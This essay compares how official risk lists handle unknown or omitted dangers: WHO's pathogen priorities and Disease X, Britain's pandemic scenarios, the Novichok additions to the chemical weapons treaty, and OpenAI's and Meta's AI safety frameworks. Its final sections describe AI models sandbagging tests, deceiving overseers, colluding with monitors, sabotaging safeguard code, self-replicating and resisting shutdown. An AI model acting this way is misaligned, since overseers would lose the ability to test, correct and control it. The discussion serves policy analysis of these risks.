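Another possible drawback of a placeholder is that it can make a broad entry easier to delete, because in principle it covers whatever the deletion leaves out. The committee removed the broad coronavirus entry and added Disease X at the same meeting, though nothing in the meeting report suggests that the committee reasoned this way. After the changes, new coronaviruses were covered only by an entry that didn't specify which virus family to study.

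### The 2024 review

WHO had planned annual reviews, and Si Mehand and colleagues hoped that a review of the method in late 2018 or 2019 would also produce criteria for removing diseases from the list. But Health Policy Watch's *WHO consults scientists over pathogens with pandemic potential* notes that the 2018 list was still the latest in January 2024. Mpox caused an international emergency in the meantime. Experts at the 2018 meeting had stressed the danger of mpox, then called monkeypox, but too few had nominated it for the committee to consider it formally. WHO supported research on mpox and COVID-19 only after the outbreaks had started.

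The next review began in late 2022, and this time WHO organised it by family. More than 200 scientists from 54 countries assessed 1,652 pathogens from 28 viral families and a single group of bacteria. Each family had its own expert group, which worked as follows:

1. Members removed the pathogens they thought had little or no epidemic potential, and noted their reasons.
2. Members answered a questionnaire on every remaining pathogen, again using the Delphi method.
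3. In a second survey, members rated the risk that each pathogen would cause an international emergency, from 1 to 5. They considered how it spreads, how severe it is and whether countermeasures exist.
4. The group recommended a category for each pathogen.

Members could also answer "insufficient data". Unlike the 2017 scoring, this showed where knowledge was missing. An advisory committee then compared the families on 9 and 10 May 2024. A separate analysis had found that a few pathogens the groups had left out scored about the same as the recommended ones, and the committee reconsidered the omitted pathogens on the second day.

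The committee rated eleven viral families and the bacteria as high risk. It named more than 30 priority pathogens, counting seven types of influenza separately. The 2024 list is longer partly because it includes influenza, HIV, cholera, plague, dengue and yellow fever, which WHO had ruled out of scope in 2018.

| Group | 2017 | 2018 | Priority pathogens in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronaviruses | MERS; other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases, such as SARS | MERS and SARS | Two subgenera, one including the MERS virus and the other the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 |
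| Filoviruses | Filoviral diseases, including Ebola and Marburg | Ebola and Marburg virus diseases | Zaire, Sudan and Marburg viruses |
| Phenuiviruses | Rift Valley fever; SFTS | Rift Valley fever | SFTS virus |
| Unknown threats | Any disease from the decision instrument | Disease X | Pathogen X (a separate category) |

The new coronavirus entries again cover undiscovered viruses. WHO still listed filoviruses by individual species, so the family approach did not broaden every entry.

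### Prototypes and Pathogen X

WHO's main addition was the prototype pathogen, a virus that researchers study as a stand-in for its relatives. If they learn which part of the prototype provokes a protective immune response, they may be able to design a vaccine that targets the matching part of a related virus. A drug that blocks an enzyme common to the whole family might work against several members without being modified.

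Besides how dangerous a virus was, the experts considered how much scientists already knew about it, whether an animal model reproduced the human disease, and how safely laboratories could handle it, so a prototype is not always the most dangerous virus in its family. Smallpox is a priority pathogen, but almost nobody can work with the virus, so the committee chose the mpox virus and vaccinia, a milder relative that gives cross-protection and that laboratories can handle at a lower level of containment. It picked four prototypes for the flaviviruses because different mosquitoes and ticks carry them. The committee considered the bacteria too different from one another to choose prototypes for them.

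WHO also chose prototypes in many families that it rated low risk. It did this wherever a family had features that made an international emergency possible, however unlikely. Prototypes are therefore partly a safeguard in case a rating is wrong.

Disease X became Pathogen X, which WHO defined in two inconsistent ways. One definition, similar to the 2018 definition of Disease X, describes an unidentified pathogen that could cause a future emergency. The expert groups' working definition describes a pathogen that does not currently threaten to cause an international emergency but could after plausible changes in its biology or spread. The working definition allowed the groups to name dozens of candidates, including the virus that causes Rift Valley fever, a disease that both earlier lists had included by name. Researchers can monitor named candidates, but these do not include pathogens that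 nobody has found.

### The case for families, and the doubts

WHO explains the change with the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there. Well-studied pathogens are under the lamp because there is enough data to show that they are dangerous. Researchers then study them further, which widens the gap in knowledge between them and other pathogens. But the next pandemic could come from a poorly monitored region, perhaps one with many animal species and few laboratories. WHO's answer is to use prototypes to extend knowledge to more pathogens, and to support at least basic research on every family, whatever its rating. This addresses a problem from 2017, when the committee set aside seven diseases because it knew too little about them.

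The virologist Naomi Forrester-Soto considers the 2024 list reasonable but doubts that any list can predict much. "We have almost never predicted the next pathogen to emerge," she says in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn* (2024). This is a stronger objection to relying on the 30 or so named pathogens than to using prototypes, which would still be useful if the next threat were related to one of them.

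A longer list also gives funders less guidance about what to do first, and there is little sign of money to match it. The *100 Days Mission Scorecard Report*, from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), found no available countermeasures for any of the Blueprint's priority pathogens except COVID-19 and Zaire ebolavirus, though funding for Disease X platforms was rising at the time. In the following year's data, IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 2.0* counted no newly approved vaccine for the pathogens on its earlier list. Seven candidates had entered the first phase of human trials, and one had reached the third. By January 2026, IPPS (2026) was warning that many countries' health and research budgets were shrinking.

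### The Bundibugyo outbreak

In 2026, an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested these preparations. The virus is related to the Zaire and Sudan viruses in the table above. By 30 November, the country had recorded more than 12,100 confirmed cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

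Bundibugyo virus was not a Disease X, because scientists had already identified it in Uganda in 2007. Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years*, blame the lack of an approved vaccine on a failure to invest. WHO's 2017 entry for filoviral diseases would have covered the virus. In 2024, WHO rated the filovirus family as high risk and made Zaire virus its prototype, but did not include Bundibugyo among its priority pathogens or its published examples of Pathogen X.

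The response was fast by earlier standards. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after receiving the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks, and volunteers received the first experimental vaccines 80 days after the DRC reported its first case. But the first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo did not enter a trial to test whether it prevents the disease until 30 November, more than six months after the declaration.

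That vaccine uses ChAdOx1, the platform behind Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine. The platform let scientists design a candidate quickly, but they still had to make it and test whether it was safe and effective. Doctors also had a licensed vaccine against the prototype, Zaire virus, and began testing it against Bundibugyo in October. WHO had noted in 2024 that the filoviruses on its list do not give cross-protection, so nobody could assume the older vaccine would work. Scientists could have made a Bundibugyo vaccine and completed early safety trials before the outbreak, but they would have needed funding for a virus that was rarely in the news.

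This is weak evidence against the family approach, because WHO had published the plan less than two years before the outbreak. Vaccines would not have solved everything, since better research could not by itself have brought patients to treatment centres. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reports that 335 of the 512 deaths between 21 October and 3 November happened outside treatment centres, many of them among young children.

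### When a placeholder is useful

Disease X had the most effect where an organisation had taken responsibility for it. CEPI had staff and money for vaccines against unknown diseases, and it could choose projects without waiting for WHO. No comparable organisation was responsible for diagnostics and drugs, which got much less attention even though WHO's aims covered them equally.

The owner needs a budget that lasts between emergencies. Funding for Zika research rose from $6 million in 2015 to $243 million in 2017, then began to fall as the epidemic faded. An unknown disease has no patients or news coverage, so its funding is easy to cut unless a funder commits the money in advance. CEPI has since promised the University of Oxford up to $80 million for prototype vaccines against high-risk viral families, according to the Pandemic Sciences Institute.

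The money also has to fund work that can begin before anyone knows what the threat is. Researchers can build a platform or get a trial design approved in advance, but they can't start searching for a vaccine until someone identifies the pathogen. Prototypes fall in between, since they help only if the new threat has a relative that someone has studied. The experience with MERS suggests that such partial preparation can be very valuable.

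Finally, a trigger must turn the unknown threat into a named one with its own plan. WHO designed its decision instrument for this purpose. CEPI did this at the end of January 2020, when its *Call for Proposals* (2020) gave developers two weeks to propose vaccines against the new coronavirus, using proven technology suitable for large-scale manufacture. A trigger that depends on the next scheduled review is risky because the review may not take place, as when WHO's annual review lapsed for six years.

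An AI developer could meet the same conditions. It could give one team responsibility for unlisted risks and pay for measures that would help against any danger, such as monitoring how people use a model, investigating unexpected behaviour and maintaining the ability to withdraw a model quickly. It would also need a rule requiring it to write a threat model by a fixed date after a certain kind of finding. OpenAI's 2023 promise to look for unknown categories of risk came with a workstream on "unknown unknowns", which the company later abandoned.

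## Two official lists that left out a danger already known

A placeholder such as Disease X covers dangers nobody has identified, but officials can also leave out a danger they know about. Before COVID-19, the British government's list of national risks had no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic, although a coronavirus had caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, did not add the Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, about 25 years after newspapers first reported on them.

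### How Britain scored national risks

From 2005, a Cabinet Office unit called the Civil Contingencies Secretariat produced the National Risk Assessment, a classified list of domestic emergencies that might happen within five years. In 2019 it merged this with a separate assessment of wider security threats. It also published a public version, the National Risk Register.

The Secretariat represented each group of similar risks by a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, instead of listing every form a risk could take. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives two of the conditions for including a scenario. It had to be likely enough, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. It also had to be informative and representative of the consequences planners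 should expect.

Officials then scored each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. They put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, based on the three that occurred in the twentieth century. That comes to about 14% over five years.

The scenarios also shaped what the country prepared for. The 2016 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), explains how officials turned them into national planning assumptions. These assumptions described consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass deaths or disrupted food supplies. Officials based each assumption on the risk likely to cause the most severe version of the consequence. The scenarios therefore determined which capabilities people thought they needed, much as threat models do in AI frameworks.

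### Two disease scenarios

The assessments held only two scenarios for human infectious disease. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was a much smaller outbreak of an "emerging infectious disease" other than influenza. Hallett compares the figures in three editions:

| Edition | Influenza deaths | Influenza casualties | Emerging disease deaths | Emerging disease casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
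| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The 2014 entry for pandemic influenza, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza type disease (pandemic)* (2024), scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and is rated "very high" overall. The 2016 entry for a new infectious disease, in the Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2024), scores 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and is rated "high". Officials gave both the same likelihood score, so the new disease ranked lower only because they expected it to do far less harm.

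That expectation came from SARS. The 2014 entry, also released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), applied a fatality rate of up to 10%, taken from the SARS outbreak, to 2,000 cases, which gives 200 deaths. The worst case for a new disease was therefore based on an outbreak that health workers had contained.

The government's own experts had been more cautious. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens called a new respiratory disease "likely" but said it could not otherwise estimate its likelihood or impact. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2023) includes the Department of Health's form for the risk, on which officials rated their confidence in the likelihood as low and in the impact as moderate.

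In 2019 the department specified that the new disease would be airborne. The department's entry, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Disease* (2024), states that an airborne disease is more likely to spread rapidly between people and can make contact tracing harder. Yet the scenario still assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak, and its death toll stayed at 200.

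The influenza scenario, by contrast, left out the effect of countermeasures because officials could not predict how well they would work against an unknown virus. The two death tolls are therefore hard to compare, since the influenza toll is for an epidemic that nobody slowed and the other is for an outbreak that health workers stopped early. Neither scenario covered a new disease that escaped contact tracing.

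By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* (2024). This was over a thousand times the figure in the emerging disease scenario, but well below the figure for influenza. Britain had planned for a death toll this high, but not for the measures that might have reduced it.

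### What the Inquiry found

Hallett's July 2024 report concludes that the UK was ill prepared for a pandemic, although in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought it was one of the best prepared countries. The report identifies five flaws in how the UK assessed risk.

Officials relied on one pandemic scenario, influenza, and assumed it could represent every kind of pandemic. As a result, they gave too little thought to the different skills, equipment and staff that another disease might require. The assessments also gave false reassurance by repeatedly stating, from 2008 to 2019, that the Department of Health had a national plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans by two public health agencies, and Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

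Planners also concentrated on coping with illness and death, and paid too little attention to stopping the disease from spreading. The UK Government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* describes a national rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The rehearsal began in week seven of the imagined response, with up to half the population affected, so participants practised managing the peak but not the first weeks, when containment might still have worked. The planning assumptions may have encouraged this focus because they described the consequences of an emergency rather than ways to avoid them, such as a system for testing and tracing people.

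Officials had heard this criticism before. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point twice in 2014. Three years later, the board overseeing the next assessment said that supporting decisions about prevention was admirable, but worried that it would make the document less agile.

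Hallett also found that the assessments defined vulnerability narrowly, with little about poverty, and had too little connection to what the health service could do. None had considered the effects of a lockdown. The 2020 lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland largely copied the method, so their assessments had the same flaws. Scottish officials, for example, mainly replaced the UK's population figures with Scotland's.

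SARS and MERS had already shown that another coronavirus might cause a pandemic. Hallett therefore rejected the argument of several witnesses who defended the assessments by calling COVID-19 a "black swan" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. WHO had also recognised the danger, since its 2017 priority list was broad enough to include new coronaviruses.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had a better defence. She argued that no government can plan for everything, that Britain relied on adapting its general capabilities quickly, and that her staff lacked the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world also considered influenza the greatest danger, and Hallett agrees that it still is. That is a good reason to put influenza first, but it does not justify a worst case of 200 deaths for a new airborne disease. The department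 could have added a larger scenario without trying to plan for everything.

Hallett had the benefit of hindsight. In the letters the report quotes, Walport and his successor, Patrick Vallance, discussed prevention and the links between risks but did not ask for a coronavirus scenario. The experts' 2013 advice is stronger evidence that officials made an avoidable mistake, because the experts warned them at the time that nobody could estimate the impact.

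Hallett also recommends giving less weight to likelihood, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had in 2021. This is sensible for rare disasters, but it would not have corrected this error, because officials already considered a new disease quite likely. A coronavirus pandemic would also have easily exceeded the minimum likelihood, which was a 1 in 20,000 chance in five years, or roughly one event every 100,000 years. The requirement for representative scenarios probably contributed more to the error, since officials thought influenza already represented pandemics.

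### How the method has changed

The Academy's report, the first external review of the assessment, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024) shows that officials replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic pandemic in 2022. They also raised the likelihood of both pandemics and emerging diseases. The Cabinet Office now describes variations on the main scenario, including pathogens that spread by other routes. The main scenario is still an influenza-like illness, with up to 840,000 deaths and no successful countermeasures.

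The UK Government published its latest register in July 2026. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen the highest impact score and a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local organisations now review the risks. The government analyses slow-building problems separately, including climate change and the effects of AI, and departments must show how these problems could make a sudden emergency worse.

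Hallett had recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, and it has only partly done so. The 2026 guide still defends such scenarios as a basis for proportionate planning, and its pandemic scenario still assumes that half the population falls ill, as the influenza scenario did in 2014.

However, the UK government has also begun to assess health risks in more detail. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* gives a worst case for each of a range of diseases and other health emergencies. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reports that one of these is a novel coronavirus that overwhelms health services. This fills the gap that COVID-19 exposed, but the variations in the main register may matter more next time because they cover other kinds of disease.

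### The chemical weapons treaty's lists and general clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It combines a list of chemicals with a general clause called the general-purpose criterion. Under this clause, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use its toxicity to harm people or animals. Members may keep toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, such as medicine or protection against attack, but only in types and quantities that fit those purposes.

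The lists, called schedules, support inspections. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain the three schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. It carries the strictest rules.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could serve as weapons or ingredients but also have considerable peaceful uses.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses widely.

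The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects members' declarations and inspects their facilities. Inspectors can check whether a site holds a listed chemical more easily than they can establish what someone intends to do with an unlisted one.

Members can change the schedules without renegotiating the whole treaty. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes the procedure:

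1. One or more members make a formal proposal.
2. The OPCW's Director-General evaluates it.
3. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, decides whether to recommend it.
4. Members have 90 days to object to the Council's decision.
5. If a member objects, the annual conference of all members decides.

The OPCW's scientists can recommend a change to the list, but only a member government can formally propose one. Governments that know about a missing chemical can therefore keep it off the list by not proposing it.

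### Why governments did not name the Novichok agents

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents in secret during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote about Russian chemical weapons in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists articles on the subject in several American newspapers from February 1997, two months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect.

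Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but did not ask for them to be listed while negotiating the treaty. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, they feared exposing their intelligence sources and methods, and feared that publicity about a new class of nerve agents would help the weapons spread. The second fear had some basis, because a public list has to describe a chemical clearly enough for inspectors to recognise it, and anyone else can read the description.

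This argument weakened after Mirzayanov published technical details in a book, but American policy did not change immediately. The US State Department's *Cable 09STATE32931* (2009) told diplomats to "avoid any substantive discussion" of the book or of these agents. The published accounts contradicted one another, so officials may have worried that commenting would confirm which details were right.

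Secrecy also made it harder for the OPCW to act. Its Scientific Advisory Board considered the agents in 2011 but found no scientific confirmation of the reports. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, writes that in 2018 the board still could find no verifiable data on how poisonous the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat victims. Some member governments probably had at least some of this information. OpenAI met a similar difficulty with classified knowledge about nuclear weapons.

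### From Salisbury to the amendment

On 4 March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury. At the end of June, two people in nearby Amesbury found the same substance in a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia of the attack, and Russia denied it.

In April, Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead to a change in the lists, and Russia suggested that the Director-General draft one. Kelle writes that these governments did not fully understand that a member had to formally propose a change. No member did so until October, when Canada, the Netherlands and the United States submitted a joint proposal. Russia submitted its own at the end of November.

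The Executive Council supported the joint proposal in January 2019. In February it rejected Russia's proposal, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the proposal's five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference. Russia then dropped the disputed part. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). These were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty began, and they took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

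Agreement between Russia and its accusers was an achievement, but the delay may have let Russia avoid declaring a site. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish a research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that Russia would not have to declare the centre if it finished the demolition before the amendment took effect, because members did not have to declare facilities they had already dismantled.

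### What listing added to the general clause

The Salisbury attack was illegal even before the amendment because the general clause covered it. The clause also covered the use in Syria of chlorine, which Chemistry World cites as another unlisted chemical. The OPCW could also investigate without a listing. At Britain's request, its team collected samples, and independent laboratories confirmed that the substance matched the one Britain had identified.

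But the general clause did not provide for routine inspection before an attack. A member that held a small quantity of an unlisted agent for research or protection did not have to declare it under the rules for listed chemicals. Britain accused Russia of hiding a weapons programme for years, which would have broken the treaty regardless of the lists. Under the treaty, a member that suspects another of hiding such a programme can demand a "challenge inspection", but Kelle questions whether such a demand would do more than increase hostility.

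Since the amendment, members have had to tell the OPCW where they make or keep the listed agents, accept inspections and declare each year's planned work in advance. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt. The OPCW has also added some of the new chemicals to the database that helps its laboratories identify samples.

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok agent that was still not on the list. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that one of the new entries covered only a single chemical and not its close relatives, and that the amendment had missed another family altogether. Broader entries would leave fewer gaps, as WHO's virus families do, but Kelle argues that no list of chemicals can ever be complete.

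The general clause made this poisoning illegal too, but it could not make Russia cooperate. An OPCW team was ready to visit but never went. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia for an explanation, and Russia sent a long set of documents without answering their questions. Listing the agent would have made it subject to declaration and inspection, but would not have solved this problem, because a government can still hide a weapon after it is listed.

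### Why the two omissions need different remedies

People had foreseen both dangers, but the obstacles to acting on them were different. Britain's list had an entry for new diseases, so a check for gaps would have missed the error, which was in the entry's scenario. The other list left out the Novichok agents altogether, partly because governments that knew about them did not want to discuss them.

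More scenarios would have helped Britain but would have done little for the OPCW while governments kept their evidence secret. The OPCW needed a way to receive information in confidence and act on it without publishing the details. After Salisbury, the Director-General asked members to share what they knew about new nerve agents, but such a request could have done more good in 2011, when the advisory board first looked into them.

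An AI developer could repeat Britain's mistake without leaving any category off its list. If its only threat model for biological weapons involved an amateur working alone, its tests might show that the AI system gave amateurs little help but miss a large advantage for a trained team. The Novichok case more closely resembles that of a developer that finds a dangerous capability and fears that describing it would help attackers. The developer could keep the details out of its published framework and still give them to a regulator or outside evaluator. The general clauses in AI law can create a duty to deal with such a danger, but somebody still has to know what to test for.

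## Meta's four tests and OpenAI's five

OpenAI published no rule for choosing the first risks it tracked. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company graded its models in each category from "low" to "critical". After accounting for safeguards, it would release a model only if every grade was "medium" or below, and develop one further only if every grade was "high" or below.

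OpenAI described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Each category covered several dangers. Persuasion included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Model autonomy included a model's ability to do AI research, copy itself, and survive without help.

The company's reasons for this grouping were mostly practical. Specialists could design the tests and safeguards for their own field, testers could adapt a model to bring out one kind of ability at a time, and a short list was easier to manage. These are good reasons to group dangers this way, but they do not explain why a particular danger is on the list or missing from it.

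OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and added a workstream for "unknown unknowns". Its Preparedness team was to follow new research, watch for misuse, and propose adding any new kind of risk it found. Each proposal had to include the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. The team would report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, and it could ask for a faster decision if a severe risk was developing quickly. A team was therefore responsible for finding unlisted risks, and there was a process for adding them to the list, as with Disease X at CEPI. But OpenAI did not specify a budget for this work or what kind of finding would require the team to propose a new category.

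### From a list to a screen

In February 2025, Meta published four explicit tests that a catastrophic outcome had to pass. Meta (2025) started from outcomes it wanted to prevent because it reasoned that these change less than the capabilities of AI models. The two areas that qualified were cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta wrote that it preferred to concentrate on these rather than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks".

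Two months later OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework and adopted five tests of its own. OpenAI said in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed the tests.

| Test | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal path to the outcome, and to define at least one threat scenario on that path that testers can simulate | It is possible to identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI enables |
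| Measurable | No separate test | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe (Meta's word is "catastrophic") | The effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | At least one plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using existing tools and resources | The same, but without frontier AI, and with the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline |
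| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the catastrophic effects at once, or the effects would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | The same, for severe harm |

OpenAI sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its 2023 definition used the same financial figure but referred to "many individuals" rather than thousands. Meta gave no figure for either kind of harm.

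At both companies, a risk that fails any one test stays off the list, however severe it is. WHO's test for countermeasures works the same way.

OpenAI's fifth test was only partly new, because Meta had already required a scenario that testers could simulate. OpenAI went further by requiring test results to rise and fall with the danger, which is harder to establish than whether a model can complete a simulated attack.

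### What passed

OpenAI has not published whether each category meets each test. It explained some of its decisions in the new framework, and much of the reasoning for the others is clear from the thresholds. The table below shows how the 2023 list changed.

| In 2023 | Tracked from 2025 | Research category from 2025 | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | | |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | |
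| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication and adaptation | |
| Persuasion | | | Persuasion |
| "Unknown unknowns" | | | The workstream |

OpenAI also created two research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which had not been separate entries in 2023.

Biological weapons fit the tests best. They have a simple threat model, in which an AI model helps someone with basic technical training make a known agent. OpenAI addresses the "net new" test by comparing this help with what the same person could do with unlimited use of 2021 tools. At the Critical level, it expects that a new agent could kill millions of people and that society would have few safeguards against it. Its model evaluations cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, including laboratory troubleshooting.

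The case for tracking chemical weapons is weaker. OpenAI considers them less dangerous than biological weapons, so it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A model unusually good at chemistry could therefore do more harm than its biological test results indicate.

Cybersecurity passed for the reasons given earlier, chiefly that a model could remove the shortage of skilled labour that limits attacks. OpenAI also tracked it because a model that could act by itself for long periods and break out of its test environment might defeat the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

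AI self-improvement means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. OpenAI wrote that this could cause a rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow, and described the risk as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which are three of the five tests. On measurement, it noted that self-improvement needs different evaluations from the rest of model autonomy. A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

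Severity is the hardest test to apply to self-improvement, because faster research does not injure anyone directly. The harm would come from research results that the company had not had time to check. OpenAI accepted indirect harm as grounds for tracking self-improvement, but cited the lack of direct harm as a reason not to track some other risks.

### Why five risks became research categories

OpenAI gives two reasons for studying a risk without fully tracking it. Either the company needs more research before it can measure the risk rigorously, or the capability causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk.

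Nuclear and radiological weapons belong to the first group because OpenAI could not study them fully without classified information. Autonomous replication and adaptation also belongs there because OpenAI considered its threat models too immature. This category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, gain resources, resist shutdown and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI's 2023 framework had rated a model Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. OpenAI dropped that threshold in 2025, leaving only the possibility that it could later make replication a tracked category.

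The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this change in a long critique titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepted the demotion of nuclear risk as reasonable prioritisation, but argued that autonomy was advancing fast and cited a new benchmark, RepliBench, as evidence that models were close to replicating by themselves. This argument concerns how near the danger was, whereas OpenAI's stated problem was that the path from replication to severe harm was unclear. RepliBench makes replication easier to measure, but does not show how it would lead to severe harm.

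Sandbagging means deliberately performing differently, usually worse, in a safety test than in real use. Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers, colluding with the models that monitor for misbehaviour, and planting flaws in a safeguard's code. Both are mainly dangerous in combination with something else, as when a sandbagging model has dangerous abilities to hide.

Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI now plans to rely on safeguards when it releases dangerous models, so a model that can defeat those safeguards poses a risk of severe harm. This seems right, and it is hard to see why an indirect path to harm should count for self-improvement but not for the ability to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's best defence is that it intends to address such abilities wherever they matter. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a tracked category and can undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for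 those safeguards must hold up against that ability. If a model may be sandbagging, testers can use a cautious upper estimate of its real performance.

OpenAI lists these only as "potential" responses. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the research categories but found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them. The same uncertainty applies to long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. This ability could trigger a review of the safeguards against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, but only if someone has tested for the ability.

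### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, a change Fortune put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Under the 2023 framework, a model was High if it was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and OpenAI expected that such a model could dramatically affect elections. A model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

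The company's stated reasons for removing the category were that persuasion needs solutions from society as a whole and fits the framework's criteria poorly. It did not argue that its models were less persuasive than it had feared. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also supported bills in Florida and California on identifying the origin of AI-generated content.

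OpenAI never stated which test persuasion had failed. Mowshowitz could find only one that would exclude it on technical grounds, "instantaneous or irremediable". But OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that severity was at least as important. That definition covers deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A campaign that decided a national election would not qualify unless it also led to such harm, so a company using this definition can leave out serious damage to democracy without judging how likely it is.

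Stein-Perlman thought the removal was probably right, being less concerned about models that change people's opinions than about manipulation and deception. OpenAI still covers some of the latter, since deception is now part of "undermining safeguards" and the definition of long-range autonomy includes social engineering. It mainly stopped tracking influence over large numbers of people.

Mowshowitz's strongest point is that a sufficiently persuasive model may already have won over the people who would have to stop it. It could even convince its testers that it is not very persuasive. This concern is weak for a model that writes as well as a newspaper columnist, because societies have long experience of columnists. But relying on society as a whole to respond to a model at OpenAI's old Critical level would be a poor plan.

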